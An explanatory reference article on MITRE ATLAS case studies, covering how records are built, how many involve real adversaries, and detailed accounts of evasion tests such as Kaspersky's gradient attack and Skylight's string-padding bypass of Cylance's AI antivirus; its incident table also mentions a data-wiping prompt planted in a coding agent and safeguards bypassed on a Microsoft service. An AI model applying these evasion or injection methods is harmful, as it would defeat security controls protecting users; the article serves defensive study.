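# MITRE ATLAS case studies of attacks on machine learning systems

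## What an ATLAS case study records

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a public knowledge base of how adversaries attack AI systems. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains it and modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. ATLAS contains lists of attack methods and defences, as well as case studies, each a step-by-step account of one attack or campaign.

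MITRE publishes all of this as a single structured text file. The July 2026 edition, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), contains 68 case studies, 18 labeled "incident" and 50 labeled "exercise". The conclusions a reader can draw from them depend a good deal on how MITRE builds a record and which attacks it accepts.

### The parts of a record

A record begins with a name, an identifier and a description, which may be one sentence or several paragraphs long. It then gives the type, which is either incident or exercise. The actor is whoever carried out the attack, and entries range from "Unknown" to a named corporate red team (a group that attacks its own organisation's systems, or a client's, to find weaknesses). The target can be a product, a company or a whole population. For PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers uploaded a doctored language model to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, MITRE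 lists the target as "HuggingFace Users". The reporter is the party that revealed the attack. Exercises tend to lack one, presumably because the people who ran the attack also wrote it up. The references are the articles, papers and press releases behind the account. The record of a Californian unemployment fraud has seven, and several other records have none.

MITRE gives each attack a date and a granularity, so "1 January 2020" with the granularity "year" means only that the attack happened at some point in 2020. MITRE also records when it created the entry and when it last changed it. The creation date is sometimes wrong. For the record of a malicious package that reached users of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, it is 3 February 2022, more than ten months before the attack.

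The case study then lists the steps of the attack. Each has a short description, a tactic, a technique and a pointer to any step that follows. A tactic is the attacker's aim at that point, and a technique is the method for achieving it. The July 2026 file has 16 tactics, including Reconnaissance (gathering information about the target), AI Attack Staging (preparing the attack on the model) and Impact (manipulating, disrupting or destroying the system).

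MITRE can file the same technique under different tactics, depending on the attacker's aim. For example, the technique Evade AI Model means fooling a model with a crafted input. MITRE filed it under Defense Evasion when researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks slipped malicious web traffic past a detector. It chose Initial Access for a case in which two people in China fooled the face recognition of a Shanghai tax office, because doing so let them into the tax system. Each tactic is MITRE's interpretation of what the attacker wanted, so counts of tactics across the case studies depend on those interpretations.

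### Incidents, exercises and the rules of entry

*Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (MITRE, 2024) gives MITRE's plainest account of the labels "incident" and "exercise", in a passing description of a batch of new cases as based on "real-world attacks or realistic red teaming exercises". An incident, then, is a case that MITRE presents as a real-world event, and an exercise is one that researchers or a red team carried out.

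The border between MITRE's labels "incident" and "exercise" is blurry, and the label alone does not show whether the actor was hostile. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, left a code repository open to anyone who registered an account, and researchers at the security firm spiderSilk got in. MITRE labels this case an incident. MathGPT was a public web application that used a language model to answer maths questions. An individual tinkerer attacked the live application, obtained its secret access key, made it hang and then told its developers. MITRE labels this case an exercise, although its own description uses the phrase "In this incident". In both cases an outsider probed a live system without any sign of hostile intent.

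The distinction also came late to some of the records. In MITRE's *Case Studies Page*, which presented the first eleven cases, every entry had the heading "Summary of Incident", red team exercises included. The same page sets out three conditions for anyone who wants to submit a case:

- The attack exploits at least one vulnerability that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a machine learning system.
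- The system is a production, commercial one, whether a cloud service or a model inside a device.
- The submitter has permission to share the information or has published the research, and practises responsible disclosure.

None of the three requires that the attacker be malicious or that the victim suffer a loss. MITRE chose the early cases for their impact on production systems and for variety in the types of attack, the people involved (from average users to fully equipped red teams), the ways of hosting a model and the uses. Cases chosen this way are good for teaching defenders what can happen, but the share of cases of each kind doesn't show how often that kind occurs.

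ATT&CK has a much stricter standard for inclusion. MITRE's *Contribute*, its guidance for proposing additions to ATT&CK, excludes hypothetical techniques, lab-only proofs of concept, and behaviour known only from red team exercises. Most ATLAS case studies therefore could not, on their own, justify an ATT&CK entry. The two catalogues now overlap somewhat in subject because ATT&CK's October 2026 version added AI-focused techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

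Contributors submit case studies through the ATLAS website, which checks each uploaded file against a fixed template, according to the developer notes in Ecosyste.ms' *mitre-atlas/atlas-data*. The check concerns format, so a well-formed file can still describe an incident incorrectly. MITRE also runs an AI Incident Sharing scheme, where anyone can report an incident and a circle of trusted contributors receives anonymised data. MITRE and its partners may therefore know of some real incidents that never become public case studies.

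### A worked example: Microsoft Edge AI Evasion

AML.CS0011, "Microsoft Edge AI Evasion", is one of the shortest records. "Edge" in the title refers to running AI on devices near the source of the data, such as cameras, instead of in a distant data centre. It does not refer to Microsoft's web browser.

The case study's type is "exercise". The actor is the Azure Red Team, Microsoft's in-house attackers for its cloud business, and the target is given only as "New Microsoft AI Product". The date is 1 February 2020 with the granularity "month", which means February 2020. No reporter or references are listed. According to the two-sentence description, the team performed a red team exercise on a new product for running AI at the edge, and meant to use an automated system that would keep manipulating an image until the model misclassified it. The outcome is in the steps, not the description.

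| Step | Tactic | Technique | What the team did |
|---|---|---|---|
| S00 | Reconnaissance | Search Open Technical Databases | Gathered information about the target model |
| S01 | Resource Development | Acquire Public AI Artifacts | Identified and obtained a publicly available base model |
| S02 | AI Model Access | AI Model Inference API Access | Sent queries to the public version of the model and analysed its responses |
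| S03 | AI Attack Staging | Craft Adversarial Data: Black-Box Optimization | Built a system that kept altering an image until the model got it wrong, with changes too small for a person to notice |
| S04 | Impact | Evade AI Model | Fed in the altered image and caused misclassifications |

Step S03 is the central step. In outline, such a system makes a small change to the image, submits it, reads the model's answer, keeps the changes that push the answer towards an error, and repeats. It can do this using only the model's answers, without knowing how the model works internally.

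The current wording leaves it unclear whether the automated system was working against the public model or the product itself. MITRE's earlier version of the entry describes offline evasion followed by online evasion of the product, which suggests that the team developed the attack on the public copy and then used it against the product. This pattern is common in the collection, and it is a problem for defenders because they cannot see an attacker practising on a copy.

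The record describes the steps the team took but includes very little about how hard the attack was. It does not identify the product or give the number of queries, the number of images, or the success rate. It also omits whether Microsoft changed anything afterwards. The earlier version listed Microsoft as the reporter and "None" as the source, so the whole account relies on Microsoft's description of its own test. Still, there is no particular reason to doubt that the attack worked, since altering images to mislead classifiers was a familiar research result by 2020.

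### Basic attack terms

The Microsoft team's attack used *evasion*, which means changing an input so that a model gives a wrong output. *Poisoning* means corrupting the data or the model so that the model learns or contains behaviour the attacker chose. Evasion leaves the model unchanged and works on one input at a time, while a poisoned model may go wrong for everyone who uses it.

A *proxy model* is a model that an attacker trains to imitate the target, so that they can prepare attacks offline. *Model theft* means obtaining a working copy of someone else's model without permission, either by taking the files or by reproducing the model's behaviour from its answers. For copies made from answers, MITRE's early page used "replication" when the copy does the same job with generally lower fidelity, and "extraction" when it is about as good as the original. A copy too rough to use as a product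 may still work well for rehearsing an evasion attack.

*Prompt injection* is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text is in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page. A *supply chain attack* reaches victims through software, models or data they trust and install.

Attackers also differ in how much of the model they can see. With *white-box* access an attacker can inspect the model's internals, such as its parameters, while with *black-box* access an attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Real cases often fall in between. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky attacked one of their own malware detectors without being able to inspect the model. They could still work out which file features it used, because software on the user's machine extracted those features before sending them to the cloud. MITRE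 calls this a "gray-box" scenario.

### Maturity grades

In September 2025 MITRE added a maturity grade to its techniques to show the level of evidence behind each one. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as *feasible* if it has worked in a research or academic setting, *demonstrated* if it has proved effective in a red team exercise or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system, and *realized* if a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

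Each grade applies to a technique rather than a whole case, so a single record can include techniques with different grades. In the Microsoft exercise, the first step uses Search Open Technical Databases, which is graded "demonstrated", and the second uses Acquire Public AI Artifacts, which is graded "realized". Because this case is an exercise, the "realized" grade must come from evidence elsewhere.

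One incident is enough to move a technique to the top grade, realized. Searching preprint repositories, where researchers post papers before peer review, is currently graded demonstrated. If investigators found that a fraud gang had picked its target after reading preprints by the victim's engineers, the technique would qualify as realized, and the grade would be the same if a hundred more gangs did likewise. The realized grade requires only that a technique has been used, while demonstrated requires that it has been effective. Realized is therefore good evidence that some attacker thought a method worth trying, and weaker evidence about how well or how often it works.

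A technique's entry shows its grade but doesn't name the case it is based on, so a reader has to look through the steps of the incidents to find it. The Clearview AI case is one incident with a step under Acquire Public AI Artifacts. The actors were security researchers, and according to the step's text, adversaries "could have downloaded" training data. That step would not meet MITRE's definition of realized, though other incidents may well meet it.

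Defenders use the maturity grades to set priorities. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter on the ATLAS website that sorts techniques by maturity, so that users can tell emerging threats from mature ones. Filtering for realized techniques gives a defender a list of attacks that have happened at least once. That list is a reasonable place to start, but it doesn't rank the techniques by how dangerous they are.

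### From 13 cases to 68

The collection is older than the ATLAS website. It began as a page in the repository of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, the project's earlier name. The edit history of MITRE's *Case Studies Page* (2020) dates the opening text to 23 October 2020 and three of the cases to 3 December. The creation dates in the July 2026 file fit with this, showing seven cases in October, eleven by 3 December and thirteen by mid-December. There were still thirteen when the ATLAS site opened, according to MITRE's *June 2021* (2021). MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) lists two more added that autumn: the Kaspersky test and a backdoor attack on models inside mobile apps.

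ATLAS had 33 case studies by September 2025, after almost five years. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI that cites MITRE's change log, puts the total at 42 that November. Release 2026.07 has 68, the newest entered on 31 July 2026, so ATLAS added 35 cases in about ten months.

Some of the rise in that curve may reflect a surge in attacks, but MITRE also changed how it collects cases. Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS moved to monthly releases and added new submission workflows. They also say that Secure AI, a joint project with companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, helped develop more than 20 new case studies.

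Cases can also enter the collection long after the event. The Californian unemployment fraud began in October 2020, and MITRE created its record three years later. A campaign against exposed servers running Ray, a framework for large AI workloads, is listed as starting in September 2023, but its record dates from March 2025. Other cases are added sooner. Microsoft researchers reported a flaw in a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic in April 2026 and published their account in June, and MITRE had a case study by the end of July. An attack's place in the growth curve therefore depends on when somebody wrote it up for MITRE.

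## How many cases involved real adversaries

MITRE labels 18 (26%) of the 68 case studies in release 2026.07 as incidents. At most 17 of these involved a real adversary, because the intruders in the Clearview AI case were security researchers. The actor was clearly hostile in 13 incidents, but targeted an AI model itself and had a clear effect on a victim in only five.

The other 50 cases each list researchers, a red team or a lone tinkerer as the actor, and none describes an attack by a criminal or a spy. A closer reading could therefore lower the count of 18 but not raise it.

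The share of incidents has stayed fairly level as the collection has grown. Incidents make up four of the first 13 cases (31%), which MITRE had by the end of 2020, seven of the next 29 (24%), added up to November 2025, and seven of the 26 added since (27%). This is poor evidence that real attacks are keeping pace with research. The groups are so small that relabelling one case moves the share by several points, and MITRE sometimes adds several cases of the same kind in a row. The three it entered on 24 December 2025 are all incidents, and the latest ten are all exercises.

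### Three stricter tests

The label "incident" covers both a fraud worth tens of millions of dollars and a piece of malware that didn't work, so the table below shows how each case does on three further tests. The answers are this reference's classification, not MITRE's.

An actor counts as hostile if they set out, without consent, to harm the target or its users or take something from them. Someone who breaks in to expose a weakness does not count, even without permission. An effect on a victim means a real person or organisation lost money, data, control of a system or something else of value, or a system in use gave a wrong result. A tool on sale, a prototype or a payload that failed to run is not enough. The model was the target if the attacker went after its decisions, learning, safeguards or capability. This excludes attacks on ordinary software around AI and attacks in which AI was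 only the attacker's tool. "Arguable" means the public evidence supports either answer.

| Case | Hostile actor? | Effect on a victim? | Model as target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal: altered ransomware samples (CS0002) | Arguable: motive unknown | Yes: vendors classed files that mostly don't run as ransomware | Yes: learning |
| Camera hijack: fraud through a Shanghai tax office (CS0004) | Yes | Yes: $77 million | Yes: judgement |
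| Clearview AI: exposed code repository (CS0006) | No: researchers | Yes: outsiders reached private files | No: ordinary software |
| Tay: abuse taught to a Microsoft chatbot (CS0009) | Yes | Yes: abusive posts, then shutdown | Yes: learning |
| PyTorch: fake software package (CS0015) | Arguable: uploader claims research | Yes: users' data taken | No: ordinary software |
| ID.me: unemployment fraud in California (CS0017) | Yes | Yes: at least $3.4 million | Yes: judgement |
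| ShadowRay: hijacked Ray servers (CS0023) | Yes | Yes: stolen computing power | No: ordinary software |
| LLMjacking: stolen access to cloud language models (CS0030) | Yes | Yes: unauthorised use of accounts | Arguable: capability, reached with stolen credentials |
| Malware in models on Hugging Face (CS0031) | Arguable: uploader unknown | No: no known victim | No: ordinary malware |
| Phishing pages with altered logos (CS0032) | Yes | Arguable: fooled one model, not the whole detector | Yes: judgement |
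| ProKYC: deepfake tool for passing identity checks (CS0034) | Yes | No: tool on sale | Yes: judgement |
| SesameOp: malware controlled through an OpenAI service (CS0042) | Yes | Yes: months inside a system | No: AI as a tool |
| Skynet: malware with a message for AI malware detectors (CS0043) | Arguable: author unknown | No: prototype, and the message failed in tests | Yes: judgement |
| LAMEHUG: malware using commands from a language model (CS0044) | Yes | Arguable: infections mentioned, no theft described | No: AI as a tool |
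| Amazon Q: data-wiping prompt in a coding tool (CS0047) | Yes | No: failed payload | No: AI as a tool |
| Postmark: fake email package for AI agents (CS0053) | Yes | Yes: emails copied | No: ordinary software |
| Distillation: rivals training on Claude's answers (CS0056) | Yes | Yes: 16 million queries | Yes: capability |
| Storm-2139: safeguards bypassed on a Microsoft service (CS0057) | Yes | Yes: customers' accounts misused | Yes: safeguards |
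| Total | 13 yes, 4 arguable, 1 no | 12 yes, 2 arguable, 4 no | 9 yes, 1 arguable, 8 no |

Of the 13 cases with a clearly hostile actor, nine also had a clear effect on a victim. Five of those nine were clear attacks on a model: the camera hijack, Tay, the ID.me fraud, the distillation of Claude and Storm-2139. Counting every arguable answer as a yes raises the three counts from 13, 9 and 5 to 17, 13 and 8. The last count then also includes VirusTotal, the phishing logos and LLMjacking.

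Eight cases fail the question about the model, more than fail any other question. In five of them, the way in was ordinary software or files, such as Clearview's repository or the fake Postmark package. In the other three, the attacker used AI as a tool. For example, SesameOp's operators passed their commands through an OpenAI service, and the Amazon Q attacker tried to turn a coding agent against its users. Anyone who runs AI systems should care about such attacks, but they are weak evidence that criminals know how to fool or corrupt a model.

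MITRE lists the actor as unknown in the four cases where hostility is arguable. An unknown actor doesn't by itself make a case arguable. Nobody has named the people who hijacked the Ray servers either, but they used other people's computers for months, so their intent is clear. In the VirusTotal case, somebody flooded the malware-sharing platform with altered copies of one ransomware file, and the investigators did not establish why. Skynet's author left the program unfinished, so it displayed the files it had gathered instead of sending them anywhere. It could be a criminal's early draft or a researcher's experiment.

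The malicious models on Hugging Face look more like the work of a real adversary, because they would have given their uploader control of any machine that loaded them. But the payload alone doesn't establish hostile intent, since Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, put the same kind into its own models to demonstrate a weakness. MITRE labels the Unit 42 case an exercise.

LLMjacking is arguable for a different reason. Thieves used stolen cloud credentials to run language models and set up a way to pass the access on to other criminals. They wanted the models' capability, but the models worked as intended and the weak point was the credentials, so a strict reader would classify the case as ordinary account theft.

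Some of the plain "yes" answers also depend on the definitions. The actors in the distillation case are three AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and the account comes from their competitor Anthropic. They count as hostile here because, by that account, they took something of value without consent. A reader who reserves "adversary" for criminals and spies would exclude this case, leaving four. ProKYC could instead be added to the count. Its sellers presumably have customers, some of whom have probably opened fraudulent accounts, but MITRE's steps describe how a criminal could use the tool, not a fraud that somebody observed.

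### Clearview AI: an incident without an attacker

Clearview AI's tool searches publicly available photos for matching faces, and law enforcement agencies have used it. In April 2020 the news site TechCrunch reported that Dubai-based spiderSilk had found Clearview's code repository exposed. According to Biometric Update's *Server misconfiguration leaks source code for Clearview AI biometrics apps*, the repository had a password, but a badly configured server let anyone log in as a new user. That gave access to source code, secret keys and the credentials for Clearview's cloud storage.

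The storage held finished and unreleased versions of Clearview's apps. Engadget's *Server screw-up exposes Clearview’s facial recognition AI software* adds that the exposed material included tokens for Slack, the workplace chat service, that would have let anyone read the company's internal messages without a password. MITRE also mentions 70,000 video samples.

Clearview's founder, Hoan Ton-That, played down the damage, saying in a statement quoted in IAPP's *Misconfigured server exposes Clearview AI’s internal data* that no personally identifiable information, search history or biometric identifiers were exposed. Inverse's *Clearview AI somehow gets even sketchier* reported that he also complained to TechCrunch of constant hacking attempts against the firm. If he was right, people with worse intentions than spiderSilk's were trying to get in, but none of these accounts identifies anyone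 else who found the open repository.

MITRE divides the case into four steps, and only the first two happened. A researcher registered an account on a badly configured server, then used credentials from the repository to open the cloud storage. The third step is a hypothetical download of training data. In the fourth, future releases of the product "could have been compromised", which would have degraded the face recognition or made it malicious. There is no evidence that anyone attempted either of these last two steps, so the part of the case that concerns machine learning is hypothetical.

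The Clearview record even looks like an exercise, because it lists no reporter. The other 17 incidents all list one, and none of the 50 exercises does. MITRE has also since classified very similar events as an exercise. In January 2026 a security researcher, Jamieson O'Reilly, found hundreds of exposed control panels for ClawdBot, a personal AI assistant now called OpenClaw, and obtained credentials for other services from them.

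The label "incident" is reasonable because security teams often use it for any unplanned exposure, whoever discovers it, and nothing suggests that Clearview invited spiderSilk in. Used this way, the label doesn't imply that an adversary was involved. In a count of adversaries, the case belongs with the exercises, which makes 17 incidents and 51 exercises.

### The PyTorch package: an attacker who claimed to be a researcher

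PyTorch's developers publish early versions of their library, called "nightly" builds, for people who want the latest changes. In December 2022, the nightly builds for Linux relied on a smaller package called torchtriton, which the developers kept on their own server. Somebody registered the same name on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python software. The standard installer fetched the stranger's version because PyPI takes precedence over other sources (PyTorch, 2022). Security researchers call this trick dependency confusion.

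The fake package contained a program that gathered the computer's name, the user's name, the current folder and the environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys. It also read the first 1,000 files in the user's home folder and the contents of the folder that holds SSH keys, which give access to other machines. It sent this data out in encrypted DNS queries, the lookups that computers normally use to find addresses on the internet. It could not send files of about 100 kilobytes or more.

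Anyone who installed a Linux nightly build with the standard installer between 25 and 30 December could have received the package. Installing it did no harm, because the program ran only when a user's code loaded the triton component, which PyTorch says does not happen by default. Users of the stable releases were safe. The developers learned of the package on the afternoon of 30 December. They withdrew the affected builds, renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder on PyPI so that nobody could repeat the attack. They did not estimate in their notice how many people lost data.

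On 1 January 2023 a person claiming to be the uploader told the news site BleepingComputer that the upload was security research and denied any malicious intent, SC Media reported. They said they had collected more data than in earlier work on dependency confusion, where a computer's name, username and current folder had often not been enough to identify the victim. They apologised and said they had deleted all the data. The cloud security company Wiz (2022) also records the denial in its catalogue of incidents.

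Other accounts describe the upload as a plain attack. Sophos, another security company, wrote that the attackers acted "malevolently". MITRE lists the actor as unknown and omits the claim, although one of its two references is a BleepingComputer article.

The explanation is only partly convincing. Researchers do plant packages to test for dependency confusion, and they need to find out whom to warn. But the program read each user's configuration file for Git, the common tool for tracking changes to code, and that file usually contains the developer's name and email address. Also taking private keys and a thousand personal files would add little to help identify the user. No outsider can confirm that the uploader deleted the data. Whatever the motive, the people affected needed new keys because theirs had been copied from their machines.

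In January 2026 O'Reilly published a poisoned add-on for ClawdBot on a public registry, and 16 people downloaded and ran it within eight hours. O'Reilly used the access only to warn them. MITRE labels the case an exercise, although the people who ran the code had not agreed to take part. The MathGPT exercise also affected a live service, causing it to hang.

Whether or not an attack affected outsiders, MITRE seems to call it an "exercise" when a researcher has publicly claimed the attack and an "incident" when nobody has or when the actor was plainly hostile. Clearview AI is the exception to this pattern.

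### Why the share of incidents is not a rate of attack

ATLAS cannot be used to calculate a rate of attack because it counts neither all attacks nor the systems at risk. Its 18 incidents and 50 exercises are the cases that somebody found, wrote up and got into the collection, and each of those stages favours cases from researchers.

Researchers attack systems to publish the results, and a few prolific ones can shift the totals. Embrace the Red, a security blog, accounts for five of the 50 exercises. Another four concern ClawdBot. MITRE dates those four attacks between 25 January and 3 February 2026 and entered them all on 6 February. They reflect researchers' strong interest in one new product and are of little use for estimating how often criminals attacked it.

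Security companies also have a commercial reason to contribute. Trend Micro called its own submission, AML.CS0028, "a major milestone" and the first ATLAS study of an attack path through cloud and container systems. Its researchers had found more than 8,000 private container registries (stores of packaged software) exposed on the internet, with over 1,000 AI models inside. The finding is useful and nothing suggests it is wrong, but the case is in the collection because a company that sells security products chose to write it up.

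Victims have much less reason to come forward. Of the 18 incidents, only six have as their reporter the organisation whose product or service was attacked or abused:

- Microsoft, for Tay and for Storm-2139
- PyTorch
- ID.me
- Amazon's cloud business, AWS
- Anthropic

All of these supply technology to others. Security companies reported eight more. Microsoft's incident response team, a security team at the Chinese company Ant Group and Ukraine's government response team each reported one of the remaining four. The last case, Clearview AI, has no reporter.

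No bank, hospital or manufacturer that merely uses AI appears as a reporter, although the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), the MITRE centre behind Secure AI, lists National Australia Bank, Siemens and Standard Chartered among the participants. These companies may instead share what they know through the private incident-sharing scheme.

The records also vary widely in how much activity they cover. The distillation case covers three companies, about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries. ShadowRay covers at least seven months of attacks on many organisations. An exercise is often one demonstration against one product. Counting records gives each the same weight, so even a count of a complete collection would understate how much of the activity was hostile.

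The number of cases involving real adversaries also depends on which kinds of incidents MITRE includes. Davison's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That one company's figure for one year is far larger than the whole ATLAS collection. But the account holders were misusing AI rather than attacking it, so most of the accounts would fall outside ATLAS if it included only attacks on AI systems.

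ATLAS isn't strictly limited to attacks on machine learning systems, as SesameOp and LAMEHUG show. ATT&CK's October 2026 release also lists an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure as a campaign. If MITRE put all cases of attackers using AI in one catalogue or the other, the number of ATLAS incidents would change even if attackers did nothing differently.

Delays in adding cases further distort the count, especially for recent years. The phishing pages with altered logos date from December 2022, but MITRE added the case almost three years later, on 29 September 2025. MITRE's notes for that month mention one new case study from a user submission, presumably this one. Without that submission, the case might still be missing. MITRE took about 18 months to add Storm-2139 and 13 months to add ProKYC, but it added the distillation case only five weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

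The collection has seven exercises and one incident dated 2026, which is weak evidence that real attacks have declined. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), published in August after the July release, describes intruders who exploited LiteLLM, a gateway between applications and language models, then harvested credentials and mined cryptocurrency. More incidents from 2026 will probably enter the collection over the next few years.

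### Errors in the records

Some of the dates in the file are wrong, which makes the delay harder to measure. The PyTorch entry's impossible creation date, 3 February 2022, also appears on the Kaspersky test and the backdoor attack on mobile apps, although MITRE had listed both as new in October 2021. A likely explanation, though only a guess, is that MITRE reorganised its records that day and gave them that date, and that somebody later copied it into the PyTorch entry.

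The file's creation date for ShadowRay is too late. MITRE announced the case almost six months earlier, in September 2024, so the real delay was about a year, not 18 months. The file's own date is also unreliable, because its header gives the last change as 27 May 2026 but the file contains records created on 31 July.

The attack dates need the same caution. MITRE dates the evasion of Cylance, an AI-based malware detector, to 7 September 2019, but the web address of the researchers' blog post about it is dated 18 July. Swapping the day and month would give 9 July, which is possible because it comes before the post. The date for Clearview AI, 16 April 2020, is when TechCrunch published its article, not when spiderSilk got in. MITRE lists the Shanghai fraud under 2020 but describes it as starting in 2018.

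These errors don't change the count of 18, which depends only on the labels. They do affect any chart of attacks by year, and with so few incidents, one misdated case can visibly change it. For example, moving the Shanghai fraud to 2018 would reduce the incidents dated 2020 from four to three.

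## Tests that evaded malware detectors, email filters and other models

Before chatbots became a common target, most exercises in ATLAS were attempts to make a model misjudge an input, such as a malicious file or a photograph of a face. Ten exercises dated 2019 to 2021 were of this kind. In five of them, the testers clearly fooled a product or service in use. Outsiders carried out four of these, and Microsoft carried out the fifth on one of its own Azure cloud services. In the other five exercises, the testers fooled a stand-in, or it is unclear what they fooled.

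The tests are evidence that these attacks were possible, and some also show how little an attack cost. Like the other exercises, they can't show whether criminals were using the same attacks.

In the table, "none known" means that neither MITRE nor the testers nor the vendor describes a change.

| Test | What the testers practised on | What they fooled in the end | Change by the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
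| Palo Alto Networks: malicious web traffic (CS0000) | A model built to resemble the product's | Unclear: stand-in or product | None known |
| Palo Alto Networks: botnet domains (CS0001) | A public model | The same public model | None known |
| Kaspersky: malware (CS0014) | Imitations of a test network | The test network, which resembled the product's | None known |
| Microsoft: Azure service (CS0010) | The service's own model, copied from the network | Live internal service | None known |
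| Microsoft: edge AI product (CS0011) | A public base model | Unclear: public model or product | None known |
| Skylight Cyber: Cylance antivirus (CS0003) | The product's own scoring code | Installed product | Patch in July 2019 |
| Silent Break Security: Proofpoint email filter (CS0008) | A copy trained on leaked scores | Live spam score | Advice to customers on settings |
| Berkeley: translation services (CS0005) | Copies trained on the services' translations | Live services | None known |
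| MITRE: face identification (CS0012) | A proxy trained on open data | Live commercial service | None known |
| DeepPayload: Android apps (CS0013) | Models taken out of real apps | Altered copies of the apps | None known |

### Companies that tested their own models

Malware on an infected machine usually contacts its operator for instructions, and security companies try to detect this "command-and-control" traffic. Palo Alto Networks had a deep learning model that looked for it in HTTP headers, the technical lines that accompany every web request. According to MITRE, the company's researchers used a published detector as a guide and trained a proxy model on about 33 million benign and 27 million malicious headers. The proxy detected about 99% of the malicious traffic and wrongly flagged about 0.01% of the benign traffic.

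The researchers then removed header fields that command-and-control traffic doesn't normally use, such as the one for caching, and kept adjusting the headers until they evaded the model. The proxy had classed a header from known malware as malicious with over 99% confidence before the changes, but it classed the altered packets as benign with over 80% confidence. The malware would presumably still have worked, since it had little use for the missing fields.

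MITRE lists the target as Palo Alto Networks' malware detection system and calls the last step an online evasion. But its description first covers the model the team built and then says the team queried "the model", which suggests that the team queried its own stand-in, not the product. The description is in the first person, so it is evidently the company's own account, and the only reference is the paper that inspired the stand-in. The test shows that a detector with excellent accuracy can fail on lightly edited traffic, but it is weaker evidence about the product.

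The company's second test concerned botnets, networks of infected machines controlled by one operator. Many botnets use a domain generation algorithm, which produces a long series of web addresses for the machines to try. The operator needs to register only a few of them, so blocking known addresses achieves little. Defenders therefore train models to recognise algorithmically generated addresses.

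The researchers obtained a public model of this type and ran it on about 50 million domain names from 64 botnet families. Its detection rate was above 70% for only 16 families. They then inserted one string into each name, and the rate for all 16 fell below 25%. A botnet's author writes the algorithm that produces the names, so adding a string to each would take very little work.

MITRE lists Palo Alto Networks' own detection module as the target of this test too, and says the trick evades most detectors of this kind. But the steps describe only the public model, which already performed poorly on 48 of the 64 families. Its sharp decline on the other 16 is weak evidence of how well a commercial detector would have performed.

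Kaspersky's 2021 test is much better documented. MITRE describes the target as one of the company's antimalware models, but Kaspersky says its researchers attacked a "simple but well-functioning neural network similar to our product model" that they had built themselves. They trained it on about 300 million files, half of them malware. The network examined files without running them, using features such as file size, byte statistics and the text strings inside. The researchers set the detection threshold so that only one clean file in 100,000 would trigger an alarm. At that threshold, the network detected about 60% of the malware in their test collection.

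An altered malicious file is useless to an attacker if it no longer runs, so the researchers only added new sections and strings and left the original contents unchanged. Their algorithm calculated the gradient, which shows how a small change in each feature would affect the malware score. It then changed the features to lower the score, corrected any values that a real file could not have, and repeated these steps.

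With full access to the network, this let about 89% of the malicious files evade detection. If that rate held across the whole test collection, the share of malware the network caught would have fallen from about 60% to about 7%. Adding strings alone worked for 80% of the files, and changing only the statistics of added sections worked for 73%.

The researchers then repeated the attack under gray-box conditions. They knew which features the network used and could scan files to see the verdicts, but did not look inside the network. They trained several proxy models of different sizes on files the original network had not seen. Attacks prepared on the proxies worked about as well as attacks with full access, and sometimes better, but needed more steps. Keeping a model in the cloud is therefore a weak defence if the feature extractor is on the customer's machine.

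The network stored a file's strings as a row of bits, and adding a real string may switch on several bits at once. As a shortcut, the researchers switched on one bit at a time without finding a string to match, so they were partly working on a simplified description of a file. They say greater precision would have made almost no difference.

They also tested several defences. Training a second network on the first one's scores did not help, and neither did adding random noise to the training data. Another defence was to run the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and look for unstable scores. This could catch half of the altered samples, but only while wrongly flagging about 10% of the unaltered ones. Kaspersky also describes networks in which any addition to a file can only raise the malware score. Such a design would rule out this attack, but the article doesn't report that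 the company adopted it.

Kaspersky says that fooling this model alone would not get malware past its products, which also use other models, detection rules, evidence about a file's behaviour and human analysts. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

Microsoft's test of its Azure service was more like an ordinary break-in. The red team used a valid account to enter the network, found the model file and its training data, and copied both. Using the stolen model, the team prepared misleading inputs offline, which suggests that stealing a model may be the easiest way to study it. The team then checked the inputs against the live system through an exposed interface and used them to achieve its goals. MITRE says that the team intended to disrupt the service, but it doesn't name the service, cite any source or give any figures.

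### Skylight's bypass of Cylance

In July 2019 Skylight Cyber, a small security firm in Sydney, published a way to disguise almost any malicious program from the antivirus product of Cylance, a company owned by BlackBerry. The product used a neural network to judge whether programs were malicious, including programs that were new to it. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes in detail how the firm found the weakness.

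Skylight's researchers installed the product and switched on its detailed logging, which showed a score for every file. Scores ran from −1,000 for the most malicious files to +1,000 for the most benign. Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing Windows passwords, scored −852 after the researchers changed one byte. They then reverse-engineered the software and found that they could call its scoring function directly, so they could test as many files as they liked. The engine turned each file into 7,000 features and reduced these to one number in three stages.

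After the network scored a file, a second model compared the file's features with a few dozen reference points, called centroids, for families of programs that Cylance wanted to allow or block. If the features were close enough to one of these points, the second model's result replaced the network's. Skylight guessed that Cylance had added this mechanism under time pressure to correct the network's mistakes.

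The researchers first considered making malware resemble one of the allowed programs. That would have meant matching thousands of features, some very hard to change. But they also found a clue in the list of allowed programs, where one entry had the name of an online game, which they later identified as Rocket League. Perhaps Cylance had made an exception for the game and later retrained the main network to accept it. If so, the network might have become biased towards anything that looked like the game.

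Strings were the easiest features to imitate. The researchers bought the game, extracted about 5 megabytes of strings from its main program and appended them to the altered Mimikatz file, which raised the file's score from −852 to 999. They then cut the addition to 60 kilobytes by keeping only the strings that Cylance's network used.

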